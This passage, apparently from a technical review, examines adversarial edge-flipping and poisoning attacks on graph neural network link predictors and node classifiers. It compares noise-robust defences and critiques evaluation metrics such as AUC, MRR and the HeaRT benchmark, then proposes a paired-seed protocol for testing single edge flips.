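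An attacker may do better with a simple surrogate that gives stable estimates than with a copy of the victim's architecture that doesn't. When Heo and colleagues used the older kind of estimate on their GCN, flipping 5% of Cora's edges lowered accuracy only from 81.0% to 80.6%. However, their test also differed in that it allowed edge additions and considered 10,000 randomly drawn candidates.

Two GAEs trained from different random starting weights can learn vectors that look completely different but give the same scores, because rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged. This difference doesn't affect the attack. The attack can fail, however, if the victim relies on different neighbours to predict the target or starts with a dot product further from zero.

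The effect of an edge change also depends on how the victim splits the data. Suppose the victim collects the altered network and then sets aside 15% of its edges at random for validation and testing, as Kipf and Welling did. An added edge that lands in this 15% carries no messages during training and is not used as a training example. If the attacker adds three edges, the chance that all of them reach the training graph is $0.85^3$, or about 61%. A deletion can also be wasted if the victim would have set that edge aside anyway. Experiments in which the attacker alters only the training graph, after the split, leave out this source of failure.

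### Edge changes that help the model

Some edge changes improve a model. The methods Liu and colleagues compared include both attacks and "augmentation" methods, which change edges to improve accuracy. Both kinds add and remove edges, but they choose different ones.

Their own method can either help or harm a node classifier. To help, it adds edges between nodes of the same class and removes edges between nodes of different classes. To harm, it does the reverse. Across all twelve combinations of four kinds of GNN and three citation networks, the helpful changes raised accuracy, by an average of 0.9 points, and the harmful ones lowered it, by an average of 1.3. Individual differences were often only a few tenths of a point. On Cora, the helpful changes amounted to about 20% of the edges for most models, so even a large number of flips need not do any damage.

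Influence functions can also identify edge changes that improve a model. Chen and colleagues used their formula to predict which edge deletions would lower the validation loss. Making those deletions raised SGC's accuracy on Citeseer from 71.9% to 73.7%. Heo and colleagues raised a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to 82.1% by flipping edges chosen with their own estimate, while random deletions gave 81.1%. An attacker who flips edges at random will therefore probably make some changes that help the victim, and these offset part of the damage from the others.

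In link prediction, a helpful edge would be one that fits the pattern the model uses, such as a new friendship between two people with many friends in common. Training on this edge strengthens the rule that shared friends predict a link. Removing a real but unusual friendship could help in a similar way, because the model no longer has to adjust its weights to fit an exception. However, the model then becomes worse at predicting other unusual links.

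### Training on graphs with false edges

Experiments with random false edges give some idea of how much each role matters in link prediction. In *Combating Bilateral Edge Noise for Robust Link Prediction* (2023), Zhou, Yao and colleagues added false edges to the graph that a GNN averages over, to the list of links it has to reproduce, or to both. The table gives the AUC of a GCN-based link predictor after ordinary training with 40% as many false edges as real ones.

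| Network | No false edges | False paths | False examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.869 | 0.786 | 0.805 | 0.742 |
| Citeseer | 0.832 | 0.771 | 0.785 | 0.738 |
| PubMed | 0.918 | 0.876 | 0.904 | 0.875 |
| Facebook | 0.987 | 0.967 | 0.988 | 0.952 |
| Chameleon | 0.979 | 0.943 | 0.958 | 0.950 |
| Squirrel | 0.973 | 0.940 | 0.972 | 0.941 |

(Chameleon and Squirrel are networks of Wikipedia pages.)

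False paths did more damage than false examples on all six networks. On Facebook and Squirrel, false examples alone made almost no difference. One reason may be that random false examples raise the scores of all pairs by similar amounts, and the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A targeted attacker concentrates flips around one pair, so the resulting false examples would not raise all scores so evenly.

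Zhou and colleagues write that the combined damage is much greater than the damage from either kind of noise alone. This is true on Cora, Citeseer and Facebook. But on PubMed and Squirrel, adding false examples to false paths made hardly any difference, and on Chameleon the combination did slightly less harm than false paths alone. Facebook was the only dataset where the two together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers also seem to have drawn the false paths and false examples separately, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when the same false edge has both roles, as it does when an attacker poisons a GAE.

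Deleting edges can be harmless. DropEdge, which removes a random share of the input edges in each round of training, left the AUC on clean Cora data at 0.868 and raised it on PubMed from 0.918 to 0.934. It removes different edges each round, so it is a much milder change than deleting the same edges permanently.

#### Two ways to train against the noise

Zhou and colleagues propose two defences. One of them, RGIB-SSL, makes two randomly altered copies of the graph at each training step. It adds one loss term that favours similar vectors for the same pair in both copies, and another that keeps the vectors of different pairs apart. This discourages reliance on any single edge.

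RGIB-REP uses the model's own scores to sample both the input edges and the training links, so those with low scores are less likely to be included. This tends to remove the low-scoring false links that would otherwise change the weights most. It will also discard some real but unusual links, and it can't help much once the model has learned to give a false edge a high score.

With 40% of both kinds of noise on Cora, RGIB-SSL prevented about 44% of the damage seen in ordinary training. Its AUC fell by 0.071, from 0.926 on clean data to 0.855, while that of ordinary training fell by 0.127, from 0.869 to 0.742. Comparing only the two noisy scores would give a recovery of about 90% of the loss, but much of that gain has nothing to do with noise, because RGIB-SSL also raises the score on clean data. On PubMed, RGIB-SSL lost more than ordinary training did, 0.068 against 0.043, and scored higher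 under noise only because it started from a higher clean score.

Zhou and colleagues tested nine defences built for only one of the two roles in the same noisy Cora setting. Eight made little difference, scoring within 0.014 of ordinary training. The ninth, VIB, reached 0.781.

Zhou and colleagues also used Nettack, an attack designed for node classifiers, to choose which false edges to add before training. On Cora, the chosen edges did more harm than random ones. With 40% added edges, the AUC was 0.767 after Nettack and 0.786 after random additions. On Citeseer, random edges did slightly more harm at 20% and 40%, although Zhou and colleagues describe Nettack as more severe. Evidently, edges chosen to mislead a node classifier do not always harm a link predictor more than random edges do.

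Against Nettack, RGIB-REP was the more dependable of the two defences. It lost less AUC relative to its clean score than ordinary training did, at all three noise levels on both networks. RGIB-SSL had the higher AUC in most of these tests but lost more than ordinary training in five of the six.

It is still unclear how well more recent defences would protect a link predictor. *GJDNet* (2026) reports strong results for node classification with up to 25% of the edges altered, although another method does better on PubMed when 10% or more are altered. In *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), training with random perturbations makes node classifiers more robust to up to 30% randomly added edges. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) scores each edge by how well it withstands perturbation and prunes the graph accordingly.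 It warns that defences which remove suspicious edges may also damage useful structure. Removing a real edge does more harm to a link predictor, which loses both a path for messages and a training example.

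## How the choice of test can hide or exaggerate the damage

The same fall in a link's score can count as a complete success for the attacker or as no effect, depending on the measure. Some edge flips that look harmless in published tests may therefore do real damage, and some successes may come from very small changes in score.

### Decisions at a threshold

Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the target's score crosses 0.5, so their attack success rate (ASR) does not measure how far each score moves. Suppose an attacker wants to hide ten real links, five weak ones with a dot product of 0.2 and five strong ones with a dot product of 4.

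| Attack | Score of the weak links | Score of the strong links | ASR, threshold 0.5 | ASR, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.55 | 0.98 | – | – |
| lowers every dot product by 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 50% | 0% |
| lowers every dot product by 3.9 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 50% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the two attacks look equally effective, although one changes the dot products 13 times as much. At 0.9, the model predicts only the five strong links before the attack, so only those are targets, and it is clear which attack is stronger.

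The 0.5 threshold is arbitrary. A different weight in the training loss would move many links across it without any attack, and a friend recommender that shows each user the ten highest-scoring candidates doesn't use a fixed threshold.

### Rankings against easy non-links

ROC-AUC (AUC) has no threshold, but it can also fail to reflect a large fall in scores. Suppose a test set has three real links and three non-links drawn at random, and an attack lowers only the real links' scores.

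| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Real links | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Random non-links | 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 |
| AUC | 1 | 1 |
| Real links above 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The attack has cut the real links' scores by between two-thirds and nearly nine-tenths, and the model now misses all of them. But each still scores higher than every non-link, so the AUC stays at 1. If the non-links had scores of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.15 instead, the attack would lower the AUC from 1 to 2/9, or about 0.22.

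*Progresses and Challenges in Link Prediction* (2021) defends AUC against one criticism by arguing that it is meant to measure relative ranks, not absolute loss. This defense is reasonable, since a recommender whose scores all fall together still shows the same people. But AUC compares real links with random non-links, which are usually easy to rank below real links, so it can hide the damage from an attack.

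*Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (Li, Shomer and colleagues, 2023) found that the two nodes in a random non-link almost never share a neighbour in standard tests. It also showed that a high AUC can mean little. On ogbl-ppa, a large protein network, ranking pairs by shortest-path length gave an AUC of 99.13% but a Hits@100 of zero. Hits@100 is the share of real links that outscore all but the top 99 non-links. The zero is probably due to ties, because the ends of a held-out link are at least two steps apart, and if 100 of the non-links are also two steps apart, no real link can outscore them.

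Their alternative, HeaRT, compares each real link with 500 non-links of its own. Half include one end of the link and half include the other. HeaRT selects pairs that look plausible based on shared neighbours, random walks or node features. This is closer to friend recommendation, where the system must choose which of several plausible people to suggest to one user.

The reported measure is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by each real link's rank, given here as a percentage. When hard non-links replaced random ones, the MRR of the graph auto-encoder (GAE) fell from 30.0 to 18.3 on Cora, from 63.3 to 25.3 on Citeseer and from 16.7 to 5.3 on PubMed. The order of the models also changed. On Cora, the GAE rose from tenth of 19 methods to first.

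The tenth place is not very reliable, because MRR measured against random non-links varied a lot between training runs. The standard deviation on Cora averaged 5.2 points, about 18% of the average MRR. With HeaRT it was 0.8 points, or about 6%. One reason may be that the older test compares all real links with the same non-links. If one of those gets a very high score, every link that would have been first drops to second and its reciprocal rank is halved. An attack that lowered MRR by three points could easily go unnoticed in such a test.

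Li, Shomer and colleagues did not attack any models, so it is only an inference that hard non-links would reveal more damage. If correct, it could help explain why random false examples hardly changed the AUC on Facebook in the noise experiments by Zhou and colleagues. The clean AUC there was so high that it left little room to see changes among the plausible pairs. Hard non-links can also hide damage when the clean score is very low. On PubMed, the GAE's MRR is only 5.3, so no attack can lower it by more than 5.3 points.

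### Harder tests since 2023

Several later benchmarks use harder non-links, including *Towards Understanding Link Predictor Generalizability Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) and *TGSBM* (2026), which both adopt HeaRT. *TGSBM* describes a fall in one model's result on PubMed from 65.42 to 9.90. The size of that fall is doubtful because 65.42 is far above 44.73, the best PubMed MRR that Li, Shomer and colleagues measured with random non-links.

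For networks that change over time, *FOS* (2025) adds "historical" non-links, which are pairs that were connected in the past but are not at the moment of the test. The choice of non-links can change which model scores best. In *Your Temporal Link Predictor Is Blind to Who Is Active* (2026), the existing model TPNet beats the paper's new model with random non-links, but the new model does better with historical ones, in one case by 13.69 points of average precision (AP).

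*GNNBleed* (2023) studies attacks that infer which edges a graph contains. It notes that randomly chosen unlinked nodes are often too far apart for a graph neural network (GNN) to pass messages between them, so it uses pairs two steps apart.

*Concorde* (2026) tests against every non-link in the network and describes this as strictly harder than testing against a sample. That is right for AP but not for AUC, because the AUC over a random sample is already an unbiased estimate of the AUC over all pairs. Suppose a model ranks all 543 test links in Cora above all 3.66 million non-links, and an attack then pushes 0.1% of the non-links, or 3,660 pairs, above every real link. Over all pairs, the AUC falls from 1 to 0.999 and the AP falls from 1 to 0.07. In the usual test with 543 random non-links, the sample would contain at most one of the 3,660 about nine times out of ten, and both measures would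 then stay close to 1.

*Concorde* also breaks ties at random. An attack on a simple formula can lower many scores to exactly zero, and without random tie-breaking, the result would depend on the order in which the program listed the pairs.

### The 2026 benchmark of attacks

The largest comparison of attacks on GNNs so far is *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, from May 2026. It tests only node classification, not link prediction. It ran seven attacks, one of them nearly random, on six networks, against both ordinary and defended models. Each attack made at most five changes per target. The comparison took 453,461 training runs, 354,501 to choose settings for the models and 98,960 for the attacks.

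Every attack faced the same conditions. The researchers tuned the victims and surrogates on clean data, used five random splits on most networks and repeated each test three times. They chose 50 targets that the victim classified correctly:

- ten with the highest degree and ten with the lowest,
- ten that the model classified most confidently and ten that it classified least confidently,
- ten at random.

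Earlier studies usually tested attacks on ten targets the model was confident about, ten it was unsure about and twenty chosen at random, a selection that can leave out well-connected nodes. Including those nodes lowered attack success by 9.8 percentage points on average. On Cora, the three strongest attacks succeeded on 88% of papers with one link and on 6% of papers with 14. Tuning the victim model also raised or lowered success rates, by 5.2 points on average and by as much as 19.

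The results only partly matched earlier rankings of the attacks. The table gives the average rank among the seven attacks on undefended models, where 1 is the strongest.

| Attack | Citation networks | Wikipedia networks |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.64 | 5.48 |
| FGA | 3.10 | 1.92 |
| Nearly random baseline | 6.27 | 2.33 |

Nettack, from 2018, was the best attack on citation networks, ahead of newer methods. On Wikipedia networks, where linked pages often belong to different classes, it did worse than an attack that uses no gradients. FGA, the fast gradient attack from the group behind IGA, did best on those networks. Some pairs of attacks had no earlier ranking to confirm, because the paper that introduced PRBCD never compared it with Nettack or FGA.

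The baseline randomly chooses whether to add or delete an edge at the target. It adds edges to well-connected nodes and deletes edges to neighbours with strong features. It was the most effective attack in 37 of 90 tests against defended models on citation networks, but its results vary widely. With one edge change against an undefended graph convolutional network on Squirrel, it succeeded for 25% of targets, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

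A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model is robust in a useful way. On the Chameleon network, a defence called GNNGuard deleted every edge, so all the attacks had a success rate of zero, as they would against a link predictor that ignored the graph.

A test may also use too weak an attack. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) adapted its attacks to each defence and concluded that the original papers had overstated robustness by about 40%. The 2026 benchmark mostly used attacks that weren't adapted to the defence, so some of its defended models may be less robust than they appear.

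For each target, the published procedure retrains the victim model on the altered graph but does not also retrain it on the original graph for comparison. With one change to the graph, Nettack's average success rate on citation networks was 27.8% as an evasion attack and 32.5% as a poisoning attack. Some of that difference may come from retraining alone, because the model only just classifies a fifth of the targets correctly, and retraining could change those predictions even without an attack.

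### A sound test of a single edge

To find out whether one flip matters to a target link, a researcher has to compare a model trained on the altered graph with one trained on the original. Both models should start from the same random weights and use the same data split and the same sampled non-links. The researcher then repeats this with different starting weights. For seed $s$, the effect of the flip is

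$$\Delta_s=x'_s-x_s$$

where $x_s$ and $x'_s$ are the target's dot products without and with the flip. If the dot product has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between seeds, and the paired results have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)=2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

Repeating the runs with different seeds makes it less likely that a lucky seed explains the result. Pairing the runs reduces the number of repeats needed when results within a pair are positively correlated. If each run's result has standard deviation $\sigma=1$, estimating the average effect with a standard error of 0.1 takes 200 pairs when the correlation within pairs is $\rho=0$, but only 20 when $\rho=0.9$.

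Setting the same seed may not be enough, because an added edge can shift the sequence of random numbers and change everything drawn afterwards. Saving and reusing the starting weights and samples is safer. Even then, small differences can grow during training, so the researcher has to measure $\rho$. Influence estimates can help choose which flips to test, but they can't replace these runs.

The runs on the original graph also show how often the prediction changes from seed to seed without any attack. The poisoning tests by Li, Zhuang and colleagues do not include this count.

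The next control is a random flip with the same budget, which shows whether the choice of edge matters. The random flip should be as similar as possible to the attacker's. If the attacker deletes an edge between $u$ and a neighbour with five links, the researcher should delete another of $u$'s edges, also to a neighbour with about five links. If the random flip is instead drawn from the whole network, an attack that does more damage may only show that the attacker found the right neighbourhood.

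Testing the link against hard non-links checks that it doesn't keep its rank only because the non-links are easy to outrank. The researcher should choose them from the original graph and use the same list throughout. HeaRT selects non-links partly by shared neighbours, which the attack can change, so a list drawn up after the attack could contain easier or harder pairs than the original.

It also helps to rank the target separately among pairs that include $u$ and pairs that include $v$. Deleting one of $u$'s edges can lower the scores of all pairs that include $u$, so $v$ may keep its place on $u$'s list of suggestions while $u$ drops down $v$'s list. Averaging the two ranks would hide this difference.

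For each target, the results should include the original dot product, its average change and whether the prediction changed. Readers can then see when an attack lowered the dot product a lot but not quite to the threshold, and when a tiny change was enough to alter the prediction. The targets should cover a range of link degrees and original dot products, because almost any attack would look strong on a sample of links that are poorly connected or already near the threshold.

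This test is feasible on a small network. With 50 targets, 20 seeds, and one chosen flip and five matched random flips per target, it takes 6,000 training runs. Training on the original graph adds 20 more, which all targets can share. If each run takes ten seconds, the test takes about 17 hours on one machine.
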